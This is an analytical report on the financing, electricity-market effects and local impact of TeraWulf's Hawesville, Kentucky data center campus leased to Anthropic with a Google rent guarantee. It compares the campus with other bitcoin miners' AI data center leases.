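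In June, the commission's staff also asked whether the campus would affect Zone 6 enough to raise costs for existing customers, and whether a suitable charge could offset the increase. The commission approved the agreement as filed in April, without such a charge, so the adders are the main compensation. The adders go to Big Rivers and Kenergy, but any price increase would also affect customers of other utilities in the zone.

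The size of the effect will depend on how much spare capacity MISO has when the campus opens. Energy Central (2026) reported in May that the region did not face a shortage for the 2026/27 planning year, but that year ends before the campus is due to start up. In TeraWulf's favor, the same site drew about 480 MW from the grid until 2022, so the data center only restores old demand compared with 2021. It still adds to today's demand, while many other data centers are doing the same.

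The commission had already worried about market prices in 2023, when it considered an electricity contract for a cryptocurrency mine in eastern Kentucky. According to Mountain Citizen's *Kentucky utility regulators move to protect Kentucky Power customers from footing bill* (2023), one concern was that relying on regional markets could raise bills for the utility's other customers. That utility wanted to give the mine a discount, whereas TeraWulf will pay extra, so the commission had a better reason to accept the risk at Hawesville.

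Costs can also spread to other customers through regional transmission charges. Niemeyer reports that a lawyer for an environmental group warned the commission about this. MISO divides the cost of some large new power lines among utilities across the region. TeraWulf has to pay the campus's share of those charges, but if growing demand from data centers requires more lines, other customers will pay a share too.

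Big Rivers' own customers will probably gain more than they lose, because the payments to their cooperative are large and one campus is likely to affect market prices only modestly. Customers elsewhere in the region may pay slightly more and get nothing in return.

### Does Anthropic's electricity promise apply?

Anthropic has publicly promised to cover electricity price increases that its data centers cause. At Hawesville, TeraWulf already has to pay for grid upgrades and for the campus's own power, which leaves Anthropic to cover the effect on market prices.

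The promise ought to apply here, because Anthropic is the only tenant and its computers will create nearly all of the demand. But Kentucky customers would have to rely on Anthropic's word, because Anthropic did not sign the electricity agreement, and the agreement does not require anyone to estimate the effect on other customers or compensate them. TeraWulf did not mention the promise in its energy plan either, although the governor had asked for this kind of assurance.

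It would be hard to work out what Anthropic owes, because someone would have to estimate what prices would have been without the campus. Anthropic would then need a way to pay the customers of many different utilities. But the amount could be quite affordable. If capacity prices rose by $10 per megawatt per day and the affected utilities had to buy 5,000 MW in total, the extra cost would be about $18 million a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of the campus's estimated yearly cost. Any increase in energy prices would add to what Anthropic owes.

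### What changes for Hancock County

*Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports that local opposition had drawn attention in Washington by the time TeraWulf announced the lease. Residents at the July meeting raised concerns about air pollution, noise and water use as well as electricity bills (WEKU, 2026). Others spoke in favor of the jobs and tax revenue.

The data center will employ far fewer people than the smelter did. More than 600 people lost their jobs when the smelter closed. TeraWulf's 95 permanent jobs and up to 95 more at Anthropic would replace less than a third of those. Construction should temporarily employ another 800 to 1,000 people. When the commission's staff asked about salaries, TeraWulf said only that pay would follow market and industry standards.

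The tax estimates are more impressive. TeraWulf expects property taxes and the school district's tax on electricity to raise more than $22 million combined in the first full year of operation, in a county of about 9,000 people. The schools would receive more if electricity prices rose.

TeraWulf also projects more than $1 billion in state and local taxes over the 20-year lease. The $22 million a year in local taxes and the expected $14 million a year in state sales tax on electricity would total only about $720 million. The rest would have to come from growth in those taxes or from state property and income taxes, which TeraWulf concedes are harder to estimate. The commission noted that the local tax revenue was "not guaranteed". Elder told Niemeyer after the ruling that the data center "might not be a bad thing" because of the taxes, but he still worried about noise, pollution and bills.

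Water looks like the weakest objection. The smelter used 550,000 gallons a day. The data center's cooling system circulates the same fluid through closed loops for 10 to 15 years or longer. Each building's system holds about 1.39 million gallons, and TeraWulf expects to draw 400,000 to 600,000 gallons of the first fill from wells on the site, about as much as the smelter used in a day. The rest will arrive premixed with glycol, an antifreeze.

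On the hottest days, for about 150 hours a year, the campus may also spray water on its outdoor cooling equipment. TeraWulf estimates that this would take at most 5 percent of the water its permit allows, according to Big Rivers Electric Corporation. If the permit allows as much as the smelter used, that would be at most about 10 million gallons a year, or what the smelter used in 18 days.

Apart from its backup generators, the site will also emit much less pollution than a working smelter. Power plants elsewhere will still burn fuel for some of its electricity, as they did for the smelter. But few residents of Hancock County will compare the campus with a smelter that closed in 2022. It will be noisier than the idle site they have now and will use some additional water.

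Noise was the least settled of these issues when the commission ruled. TeraWulf had promised to stay below the applicable limits, but it filed its noise study on 27 August, six days after the approval, according to the filing list of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026). Its air pollution modeling was still in progress in June.

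## Who guarantees the rent and who pays for construction?

In July, TeraWulf told investors it expected the Hawesville lease to be "supported by an investment-grade credit", but did not name the company that would provide it. An investment-grade rating means a rating agency considers a borrower unlikely to default. Anthropic did not have one, so lenders wanted a more creditworthy company to guarantee the rent.

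On 4 November, TeraWulf announced that Google would provide the credit support. Google signed three agreements, one for each building, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement. The other parties are Anthropic, TeraWulf and two TeraWulf subsidiaries, Raylan Data and Justified DataPower. Raylan Data is Anthropic's landlord, and Justified DataPower probably holds the land.

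### What Google has promised

Google's support for a building begins when the last data hall in it starts earning rent. On TeraWulf's current schedule, that will happen between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028.

If Anthropic misses payments or becomes insolvent, Google must pay the rent due and take over as tenant after receiving notice. Under certain conditions, Google can instead pay a termination fee, which gives it the right to take ownership of Raylan Data. TeraWulf's Patrick Fleury said on the November earnings call that this fee would go toward reducing debt, Griffin reports.

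TeraWulf did not announce a maximum amount for Google's guarantee. The $19 billion in headlines is the expected rent, and 财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026) reports that Google is covering only part of Anthropic's obligations. The project's debt is probably a better guide to the guarantee's size. At Lake Mariner, Google backs $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, and TeraWulf later sold $3.2 billion of bonds for that campus. If the Hawesville termination fee also matches the debt, it could be about $5 billion in the early years. Taking over the lease would cost Google more in the long run, an average of $950 million a year, but Google would have a data center to use.

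The support ends if Anthropic reaches certain investment-grade ratings. TeraWulf has not said whether the support would resume if Anthropic later lost them. That matters because the lease runs for 20 years, long enough for a company to earn a good rating and later get into financial trouble.

Google took part of its compensation for earlier backstops in equity. It holds warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, and Fortune (2025) reports that it also received 5.4 percent of the miner Cipher Mining for backing $1.4 billion of leases. The November reports on Hawesville mention no new warrants. Fleury said the cost of the support can be recovered from the tenant, so Anthropic seems to be paying for it in cash. If Google charged 1 percent a year on $5 billion, Anthropic would owe an extra $50 million a year, about 5 percent of the average rent.

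### How the lease and the guarantee become a loan

Contractors and equipment suppliers need money long before Anthropic pays any rent. TeraWulf can borrow it by giving lenders a claim on the future rent.

TeraWulf's subsidiaries usually do the borrowing. They hold the lease and the buildings, so the project's lenders have first claim on both and do not compete with TeraWulf's other creditors. The lenders then estimate the rent left after running costs. At Hawesville, that is probably about $620 million in the first full year.

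TeraWulf has paid 7.75 and 7.25 percent on two earlier sets of Google-backed bonds. At 7.5 percent, interest on $5 billion would be $375 million a year. Repaying the loan with interest in equal installments over 20 years would cost about $490 million a year. The rent would cover those payments with about a quarter to spare at first, and more as the rent rises.

That calculation is only useful to lenders if someone pays the rent for 20 years, and Google backs Anthropic's obligations as a tenant. S&P and Moody's rate Google's debt AA+ and Aa2, close to the top of their scales, according to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). Google's backing means lenders can offer a larger loan or a lower rate. Google owes nothing if Anthropic pays its rent and TeraWulf still fails to repay its lenders, so ServerNews overstates Google's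 role by describing it as the guarantor of TeraWulf's loan.

TeraWulf also has to put in its own money, which would be lost before any of the lenders' money.

The Hawesville bonds may fall due long before the lease ends. If they run for about five years, as TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bonds do, they will mature around the end of 2031, less than four years after the campus is complete. TeraWulf would then have to borrow again to repay most of the money. It should get better terms with a finished campus and a paying tenant, unless investors have lost interest in AI data centers by then.

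### If the campus is late

Google's support does not protect anyone against construction delays. According to TeraWulf's *Risk Factors*, which the company published before it signed the Hawesville lease, its earlier backstops took effect only after a lease had commenced. The same is true at Hawesville, where one unfinished hall can delay the support for a whole building.

Anthropic could therefore be paying rent on several halls before Google guarantees any of that rent. If each building has four halls of equal size and three are open, Anthropic would owe rent on about 100 MW, or roughly $180 million a year, with no guarantee from Google. This gap should last only a few months if construction goes well. Moadel concludes that TeraWulf and its lenders carry the risk during construction.

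TeraWulf would bear the first losses from a construction delay. A six-month delay to the whole campus would postpone about $365 million of rent, while interest on $5 billion of bonds would cost about $190 million over the same period. The contract with Fluor includes some protection on cost and schedule, but Fluor is unlikely to cover all of these losses. At earlier projects, TeraWulf and some of its affiliates promised to give the subsidiaries enough money to finish construction. Lenders will probably want the same promise at Hawesville, but TeraWulf warns that such guarantees may not be sufficient.

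TeraWulf could also lose its tenant after a very long delay. Some of its earlier leases let the customer leave if construction falls far enough behind, and leaving for this reason does not trigger the backstop. If the Hawesville lease has a similar clause, the lenders could be left with an unfinished data center, no tenant and no claim on Google. Anthropic would lose less money, but it would have to find 401 MW elsewhere at short notice and might have chips with nowhere to put them.

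### If Anthropic cannot pay

Once a building's guarantee is in force, the lenders are much better protected. Rent continues if Google takes over the lease, and if Google pays the termination fee instead, much or all of the debt is paid off.

TeraWulf's shareholders have less protection. If Google paid the fee and then took Raylan Data, TeraWulf could lose most of its investment in the campus, along with the rent it expected for the rest of the lease. Century Aluminum's 6.8 percent stake in the project could lose its value too. TeraWulf would do much better if Google stayed as tenant.

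Without Google, an Anthropic bankruptcy could be very expensive for the landlord. TeraWulf notes that the law caps a landlord's claim for future rent when a bankrupt tenant abandons a lease. For a new 20-year lease, the cap is usually three years' rent, or about $2.25 billion at Hawesville. That is less than half of a $5 billion debt, and the landlord would probably not collect all of it, because Anthropic's other creditors would have claims too.

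### If TeraWulf fails

If TeraWulf failed after the campus opened, little might change for Anthropic. The lenders could take over the subsidiaries, hire another company to run the power and cooling, and keep collecting rent. American bankruptcy law generally lets a tenant stay in its building even if the landlord abandons the lease. But it does not make a bankrupt landlord keep providing power and cooling, so Anthropic would want the lenders to find a new operator quickly.

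It would be much worse if TeraWulf failed during construction. Its promise to supply more money would be worth little, and the lenders would have to either pay to finish the campus or sell it half built. Google would have no duty to help with any building it did not yet support, but it might want to because it is a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of Anthropic's main suppliers.

### How TeraWulf is raising the money

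TeraWulf has paid for the early work with short-term credit and its own money. The main construction loan is still to come.

| Date in 2026 | Source of money | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Bridge loan arranged by Morgan Stanley | Up to $500 million | 364 days, at a benchmark rate plus 2.75 percentage points |
| April | Sale of new TeraWulf shares | $1.04 billion | $19 a share; partly to repay the bridge loan and buy other sites |
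| July | Agreement to sell TeraWulf's stake in its Abernathy project in Texas | More than $450 million | For any of the sites TeraWulf fully owns |
| December | Planned bond sale led by Morgan Stanley | About $5 billion | Below investment grade; no rate yet |

TeraWulf's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms of its bridge loan, a loan that covers a company's costs until it can arrange longer-term financing. TeraWulf could draw the money in stages and had to keep at least $100 million available, including money from the loan. The loan had to end by March 2027, at least six months before the first Hawesville building could earn rent, so it would not pay for the whole campus.

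By July, TeraWulf was looking to borrow $3.5 billion, according to ServerNews. On the November call, Paul Prager said the company already had the equity its plan required and would borrow the rest at project level. If construction costs $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion and equity covers about $1 billion, TeraWulf would need to borrow $3.0 billion to $3.8 billion.

The bond sale is much larger than that. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that TeraWulf would start selling the bonds within days of 4 December and add about $1 billion of its own. The $6 billion total is about $15 million per megawatt of critical IT load, compared with the $10 million to $12 million TeraWulf expects to spend on construction.

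Interest probably explains a good part of the difference. At 7.5 percent, 18 months of interest on $5 billion would cost about $560 million, and TeraWulf will collect little or no rent from Hawesville for most of that time. Bankers' fees, a reserve for overruns and the $302 million spent acquiring the site could account for much of the rest.

TeraWulf is small for a loan of this size. Its third-quarter revenue was $76.2 million, or about $305 million annualized, which is less than the estimated interest on the Hawesville bonds alone. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) gives its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, taxes and depreciation, as a loss of $12.8 million.

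TeraWulf reported net income of about $710 million for the quarter, but only because the estimated value of its warrants fell, which produced a gain of about $728 million. Without that gain, it would have lost roughly $18 million. Warrants normally lose value when a company's shares fall, because the right to buy the shares is worth less. The company that issued the warrants records that drop as a gain, but it receives no cash to spend on construction.

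Revenue should grow quickly as Lake Mariner fills up. Prager expects leasing revenue to reach an annual rate of about $700 million by the end of March 2027. William Blair's *TeraWulf Inc Research Initiation* forecasts EBITDA of $724 million in 2027 and $1.33 billion in 2028, the year Hawesville should be opening.

But TeraWulf already owes much of that money to other lenders. It pays $248 million a year in interest on the Lake Mariner bonds, and at the end of September it still had to spend about $1 billion on construction there. At the end of March, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $77.6 million, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Reports Q1 2026 Results and New Revolving Credit Facility* (2026). The April share sale improved that position, but TeraWulf would still struggle to pay for a rescue of Hawesville out of its existing income if construction went badly wrong.

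### Google's overlapping roles

Google is involved in the Hawesville project in more ways than any other company.

| Google's role | What it could gain | What happens if Anthropic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in Anthropic | A rise in the value of its stake | The stake loses most or all of its value |
| Supplier of chips and cloud computing | Sales to Anthropic | It loses a very large customer |
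| Developer of the competing Gemini models | Customers who might otherwise use Claude | It has one less rival |
| Guarantor of the rent | Probably a fee, and more sites for its TPUs | It pays rent or a termination fee, and may gain a data center |
| Holder of TeraWulf warrants | A rise in TeraWulf's share price | The warrants probably lose value |

Google has more to lose than to gain if Anthropic fails. It might pick up some of Claude's customers, but OpenAI and others would too, and Google alone would bear the losses on its stake and its guarantee.

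The arrangement is more uncomfortable for Anthropic. Google already knows how much computing Anthropic buys from it, and as guarantor it will also learn the timing and cost of capacity Anthropic rents elsewhere. If Anthropic ran out of money, Google, one of its main competitors, could take over its Kentucky data center. An investment-grade rating would remove both that risk and the cost of the guarantee.

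### Is the financing circular?

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which then spends it on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales look strong, but it is partly paying for them itself. Google's relationship with Anthropic partly fits this pattern, since Google both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing. At Hawesville, Google guarantees the rent on a building that may hold its own chips. 智东西 suggests that Google may be backing TeraWulf's tenants to win orders for TPUs.

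Google could take several losses together, which is a more serious problem than flattering sales figures. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its rent just as Google's stake and warrants were losing value and Google's cloud sales were falling. The campus would also be harder to rent to anyone else. Google can probably absorb a loss of $5 billion, but it has made similar promises at other sites and might have to honor several of them at once.

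Google pays nothing under the guarantee unless Anthropic defaults, so the guarantee does not inflate anyone's sales. Outside investors will provide most of the construction money, and they can refuse if they doubt the project. If Google had to take over the rent, it could use the campus for its own models or its cloud customers, so it would lose much less than the rent it took on.

A strong guarantor also makes the debt easier to sell. When TeraWulf sold the Lake Mariner bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, over three times the amount on offer, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). The company paid 7.75 percent interest on those bonds. In December 2025 it priced another $1.3 billion of bonds, for the Abernathy project, at 7.25 percent, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025).

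Moody's and Fitch rated the Lake Mariner bonds Ba2 and BB, both below investment grade, even with Google's support. Construction risk is probably a large part of the reason, since Google's guarantee did not cover it. Investors accepted 5.75 percent on the debt for Anthropic's TPUs. Broadcom backstops that debt, and the lenders do not have to wait for a building to be finished.

The saving from Google's support at Hawesville is hard to estimate because TeraWulf has not offered the same bonds without it. Each percentage point of interest on $5 billion is worth $50 million a year. A saving of 2.75 points, the gap between the two parts of Anthropic's TPU debt, would be about $138 million a year. TeraWulf would receive most of that directly, even though Anthropic apparently pays for the guarantee. Anthropic may already have received its share through lower rent, because both companies expected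 an investment-grade guarantor when they signed the lease.

The replies are convincing for Hawesville alone but weaker for the AI industry as a whole, because many developers rely on the same few guarantors. Nscale, another company that wants to build for Anthropic, is also looking for a large guarantor, which ServerNews reports may be Nvidia.

### What the fall in AI shares changed

TeraWulf announced Google's support on a bad day for AI data center companies. Its shares closed 6.6 percent lower at $11.70. Moadel reports that two other converted miners were down more that afternoon, Cipher Digital by 18 percent and IREN by 9 percent, and suggests that Google's support may have protected TeraWulf from a steeper fall. Another explanation is that the Texas governor-elect had promised to halt new data centers, and all of Cipher's and IREN's planned sites are in Texas.

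The lower share price makes new equity much more expensive. TeraWulf raised $1.04 billion in April by selling 54.5 million shares. At $11.70 a share, it would have to sell about 88.5 million to raise the same amount. TeraWulf was lucky to sell when it did. If Prager is right that it has enough equity, it can build Hawesville without selling more shares at the lower price.

TeraWulf would be in a harder position if costs rose again. To cover a $500 million overrun with new shares at the November price, it would have to sell about 43 million of them, or almost 9 percent of the company. Bond investors may want a higher rate because the parent company is now less able to provide emergency money.

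The fall had not stopped the bond sale by early December, but it may raise the interest rate. After paying running costs and interest, TeraWulf would have about $245 million of the first full year's rent left at a rate of 7.5 percent, or $195 million at 8.5 percent, before repaying any of the debt.

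## How does Hawesville compare with other capacity from converted miners?

Like TeraWulf, Hut 8 is a bitcoin miner moving into AI data centers, and it is building a campus in Louisiana that Anthropic will use. TeraWulf also has an earlier campus at Lake Mariner in New York. Together with Hawesville, these two campuses total about 1,000 MW of critical IT load. A third miner, Riot Platforms, has probably leased two Texas sites to Anthropic, which would add 1,100 MW.

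### Which miners' sites will Anthropic use?

Of these landlords, only TeraWulf has announced a lease with Anthropic by name, and only at Hawesville. Hut 8 (2025) named Fluidstack as the tenant when it announced the lease at its River Bend campus in Louisiana. Bitcoin Magazine reports that Fluidstack will run the computers there for Anthropic. Hut 8 and Anthropic also have an option to develop up to 1,050 MW more at Hut 8's other sites, so the two companies evidently deal with each other directly too.

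Fluidstack is also the tenant at Lake Mariner. In July, TeraWulf said the Hawesville lease would "further expand" its relationship with Anthropic, so it already had one. Its executives indicated on the August earnings call that this relationship was at Lake Mariner. The terms of the Lake Mariner leases come from *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025) by Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack.

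| | Hawesville, Kentucky | River Bend, Louisiana | Lake Mariner, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | TeraWulf | Hut 8 | TeraWulf |
| Date of announcement | July 2026 | December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Critical IT load | 401 MW | 245 MW | More than 360 MW |
| First term | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Expected rent | $19 billion | $7.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Tenant | Anthropic | Fluidstack | Fluidstack |
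| Google's guarantee | No amount announced | Rent and related charges for all 15 years | $3.2 billion |
| Original date for first capacity | Second half of 2027 | Second quarter of 2027 | First half of 2026 |
| Status in late 2026 | Foundation work | Under construction | Partly open, with later halls behind schedule |

Riot's two leases are less certain. In August, Riot Platforms (2026) announced that a "leading frontier AI lab" had leased 191 MW at its Rockdale campus for 20 years, with expected rent of $9.1 billion. Riot did not name the lab, but Bloomberg had identified it as Anthropic earlier that day, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).

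The terms also look a lot like Hawesville's. Both leases run 20 years with two five-year extensions, both campuses should open between late 2027 and mid-2028, and the average rent per kilowatt is almost identical. Both landlords also took short-term credit from Morgan Stanley and signed before the investment-grade guarantee was final. These similarities make Bloomberg's report easier to believe, though they don't prove the tenant is the same.

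In November, Riot announced a much larger lease at Corsicana, covering 910 MW for 15 years and worth about $28 billion. The tenant is the same lab as at Rockdale, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). If both reports are right, Anthropic has rented more capacity from Riot than from TeraWulf and Hut 8 combined.

Sites that Fluidstack rents and Google guarantees are not necessarily for Anthropic. At Abernathy in Texas, which TeraWulf and Fluidstack planned to develop together, the computers will serve a "global hyperscale AI platform", according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025). That could mean Anthropic, but "hyperscale" usually refers to giant cloud companies, so it fits Google or Meta at least as well. The miner Cipher announced Fluidstack as its tenant at Barber Lake, also in Texas, without naming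 a user.

Anthropic's connection to Hut 8's second campus, Beacon Point in Texas, is through a cloud contract, and it owes Hut 8 no rent. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported in May that Hut 8 declined to name the tenant, which the Financial Times later identified as Nvidia. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic will buy computing at the site from the cloud provider Lambda. Anthropic would use roughly half of the campus.

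### What changes without Fluidstack in the middle?

Google backs Anthropic's rent at Hawesville, whereas at River Bend and Lake Mariner it backs the rent of Fluidstack, which runs the computers and charges Anthropic.

Besides making design changes simpler, the direct lease lets Anthropic decide whether to stay after the first term. At River Bend, Fluidstack has that right, with three five-year renewal options. Hut 8 must also offer Fluidstack up to 1,000 MW of future capacity at the campus before looking for another tenant. Fluidstack could renew in 2042 and rent the space to one of Anthropic's competitors, unless its contract with Anthropic prevents that. Sites with a large grid connection may still be scarce by then.

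At Hawesville, Anthropic also avoids depending on Fluidstack's finances. At sites where Fluidstack holds the lease, its failure could delay even a financially healthy Anthropic while Google, the landlord and the lenders worked out who would take over.

In return, Anthropic takes on a 20-year obligation and has to arrange for someone to run the computers. An intermediary can take on much of the long-term commitment, as at Beacon Point. Anthropic's contract with Lambda there lasts six years, while Nvidia's leases run for 15, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8’s Texas AI Data*. Someone else therefore has to find a use for the building in the other nine years. If Anthropic's contracts with Fluidstack are also shorter than the leases, it can leave River Bend and Lake Mariner before those leases end. At Hawesville, it would have to find a subtenant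 or keep paying, unless the lease lets it leave early.

At Hawesville, TeraWulf can negotiate expansions directly with Anthropic, but one fewer company is responsible for the rent. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack owes the rent even if Anthropic leaves, and Google has promised to cover part of it if Fluidstack cannot pay. At Hawesville, TeraWulf can look only to Anthropic and then Google. The loss is probably small, because Fluidstack would struggle to pay for that much space without its main customer.

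Fluidstack loses the margin it would have earned in Kentucky and any claim on later expansion there. It also avoids a debt it could hardly have carried alone, and it has plenty of other work, including Anthropic's own campuses.

Google may be slightly better off with the direct lease. When it guarantees Fluidstack, it may have to pay because Fluidstack is badly run, even if Anthropic is doing well. At Hawesville it takes on only the risk that Anthropic doesn't pay, and it already knows Anthropic well as a shareholder and supplier.

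The older deals also suggest that Google sizes its guarantees to cover most of the construction cost, which is roughly what lenders need, rather than the full rent. Its $3.2 billion guarantee at Lake Mariner comes to about $8.9 million per megawatt. At Abernathy, it guaranteed $1.3 billion, or $7.7 million per megawatt, and TeraWulf (2025) put construction costs there at $8 million to $10 million per megawatt.

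River Bend's terms are better for lenders because Google covers the rent for all 15 years. The law firm King & Spalding reports that Hut 8 sold $3.25 billion of investment-grade notes for River Bend. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bonds are rated below investment grade, and Google's coverage of River Bend's rent is probably one reason for the difference. Hut 8 also made the engineering company Jacobs responsible for everything from design to final testing, which may have reassured investors about construction.

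### Why did TeraWulf sell its share of Abernathy?

On the day it announced the Hawesville lease, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1 percent stake in the Abernathy joint venture to an investor group led by Fluidstack. Data Center Frontier puts the price at about $530 million. The buyers will pay in three installments through April 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*.

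TeraWulf had invested about $450 million, so it made roughly $80 million, or 18 percent, in less than nine months. But it gave up half of a 25-year lease worth $9.5 billion. That half would have brought in an average of about $190 million a year before running costs and interest.

TeraWulf told investors that it wanted to put the money from the Abernathy sale into campuses it owns outright, where it deals directly with the customer. At Abernathy, it shared control with a partner that was also the tenant. The sale also relieves TeraWulf of the remaining construction risk there while it finishes Lake Mariner and starts Hawesville.

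The price would cover only about 11 to 13 percent of Hawesville's expected construction cost. But the money would be equity, which has become more expensive for TeraWulf to raise since its share price fell.

After the sale, a Fluidstack-led group will own Fluidstack's landlord. A missed rent payment would hurt both the tenant and the landlord's main owner, so Abernathy's lenders will rely even more on Google and on the customer that uses the computers. TeraWulf's lenders in Kentucky don't face this overlap between tenant and landlord.

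### Is Hawesville more expensive?

Hawesville's rent averages $197 per kilowatt a month, based on $19 billion over 20 years for 401,000 kilowatts. The same calculation gives $188 for Abernathy and $155 for Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in New York, so Hawesville looks 27 percent more expensive than Lake Mariner.

Most of that gap comes from the length of the leases, because when rent rises each year, a longer lease has a higher average rent even if the first year's rent is the same. With increases of 3 percent a year, the average is 15 percent above the first year's rent over 10 years, 34 percent over 20 years and 46 percent over 25 years.

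River Bend's rent rises 3 percent a year, and the announced totals for the other leases with extension options imply similar increases. The last column below estimates each lease's rent in its first full year, assuming 3 percent annual increases.

| Site | Total rent, term and size | Average per kilowatt a month | First year, with 3% increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale | $9.1 billion, 20 years, 191 MW | $199 | $148 |
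| Hawesville | $19 billion, 20 years, 401 MW | $197 | $147 |
| Abernathy | $9.5 billion, 25 years, 168 MW | $188 | $129 |
| Barber Lake | $9.1 billion, 20 years, 207 MW | $183 | $136 |
| Corsicana | $28 billion, 15 years, 910 MW | $171 | $138 |
| River Bend | $7.0 billion, 15 years, 245 MW | $159 | $128 |
| Lake Mariner | $6.7 billion, 10 years, 360 MW | $155 | $135 |

On this measure, Hawesville costs only about 9 percent more than Lake Mariner. With the 2.7 percent increases implied by TeraWulf's totals, Hawesville would start at $152 and the gap would be about 12 percent. Construction has also become more expensive since 2025, so a new lease should cost more than one from a year earlier.

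Anthropic's costs could be lower at Hawesville, because the Lake Mariner figure is the rent Fluidstack pays TeraWulf, before any markup to Anthropic. If that markup is more than about 9 percent and the two landlords cover similar costs, Hawesville is the cheaper space. But part of what Fluidstack charges covers running the computers, which Anthropic also has to pay for in Kentucky.

Operating costs can also change the ranking. River Bend has a triple net lease, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so Hut 8 expects to keep $6.9 billion of the $7.0 billion. TeraWulf's 85 percent target would leave it about $125 of the $147 per kilowatt at Hawesville, compared with about $126 at River Bend, even though Hawesville's rent is 15 percent higher.

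Abernathy has a modified gross lease, so the landlord pays some of the running costs out of the rent. At Barber Lake, Cipher expected to keep 80 to 85 percent of the rent, according to Blockworks' *Cipher Mining inks $3B AI hosting deal with Fluidstack*. That would leave $109 to $116 of the estimated first-year rent, somewhat less than at Hawesville.

The headline value of the Barber Lake lease also grew a lot without a higher rent. Cipher first leased 168 MW there to Fluidstack for 10 years, for about $3 billion. It then added 39 MW for another $830 million and estimated that the whole lease would bring in about $9.0 billion if Fluidstack used both five-year extensions. In November 2026, Cipher announced that the lease now runs for 20 years and is worth $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Fluidstack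 seems to have committed to the extra ten years at about the price it already had.

Corsicana differs from the other sites. Riot is leasing out land with power there and expects construction to cost about $6 million per megawatt, about half of what TeraWulf expects to spend at Hawesville. The tenant will presumably have to finish much of the data center itself. Yet the estimated first-year rent is only 6 percent lower than at Hawesville, and the tenant pays nearly all the operating costs.

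Riot expects a yearly profit of about 33 percent of the construction cost, compared with the mid-teens TeraWulf had hoped for at Hawesville. If Riot's tenant is Anthropic, it accepted a much worse price in November than in July. Riot could probably charge a lot because few landlords can offer 910 MW on one site by mid-2028.

### How fast can the miners build?

The early leases had very short schedules. Cipher signed its Barber Lake lease in September 2025 and planned to complete the first 168 MW within a year. Fluidstack expected the first phase at Lake Mariner to open within about ten months of signing its leases in August 2025.

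The miners have since missed some of these dates. In November 2026, Cipher still had several halls to open by the end of the year at Barber Lake and at Black Pearl, the site that earned it its first rent from AI data centers. If Cipher finishes Barber Lake in December, the work will have taken 15 months instead of 12. TeraWulf's delays at Lake Mariner are also months at most. For Anthropic, leasing from a miner that is three months late is still much better than waiting several years for a new grid connection.

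The newer schedules are longer. Hut 8 allowed 16 to 18 months between announcing the River Bend lease and delivering the first hall, and Riot allows 16 months at Rockdale. TeraWulf's plan for Hawesville is similar. These schedules are probably more realistic, although they also reflect how much there is to build. At River Bend, the utility Entergy has to supply 330 MW, and Hut 8 is building the campus from the ground up.

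Riot has the cleanest record, but on a very small scale. It delivered 25 MW at Rockdale to the chip company AMD by the end of June 2026, less than six months after announcing the lease. Riot says the work was on time and on budget. The new Rockdale lease is almost eight times as large, and Corsicana is 36 times as large. Riot does much of its own engineering and procurement, so it will have to expand its staff quickly or hire outside contractors.

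Hut 8 has not yet delivered a data hall at either of its AI campuses. S&P Global (2026) reported in September that analysts expected Hut 8's digital infrastructure business to earn revenue of $5 million in 2026, $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. Hut 8 partly offsets its inexperience by relying on Jacobs for construction and on the equipment maker Vertiv for power and cooling. TeraWulf is similarly relying on Fluor at Hawesville.

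### Can they afford it?

Bitcoin mining no longer generates much cash for construction. In the second quarter of 2026, mining each bitcoin cost Riot $90,631, including depreciation on its machines, while the coins were worth $71,667 on average. Excluding depreciation, the cost was $49,912, so mining still brought in some cash, but not enough to replace the machines.

Riot has paid for its new business largely by selling bitcoin. It sold 20,264 bitcoin in the first nine months of the year for about $1.5 billion and had 2,418 left at the end of September. Its cash and remaining bitcoin were then worth about $950 million.

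Riot's cash and bitcoin aren't enough for what it has promised. Its share of construction costs at Corsicana is $2 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion in total, almost twice what it holds. Rockdale would cost another $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion at TeraWulf's current prices, though lenders should cover most of that. Riot could still sell new shares, since it has issued none this year, and its stock rose more than 14 percent on the morning it announced the Corsicana lease.

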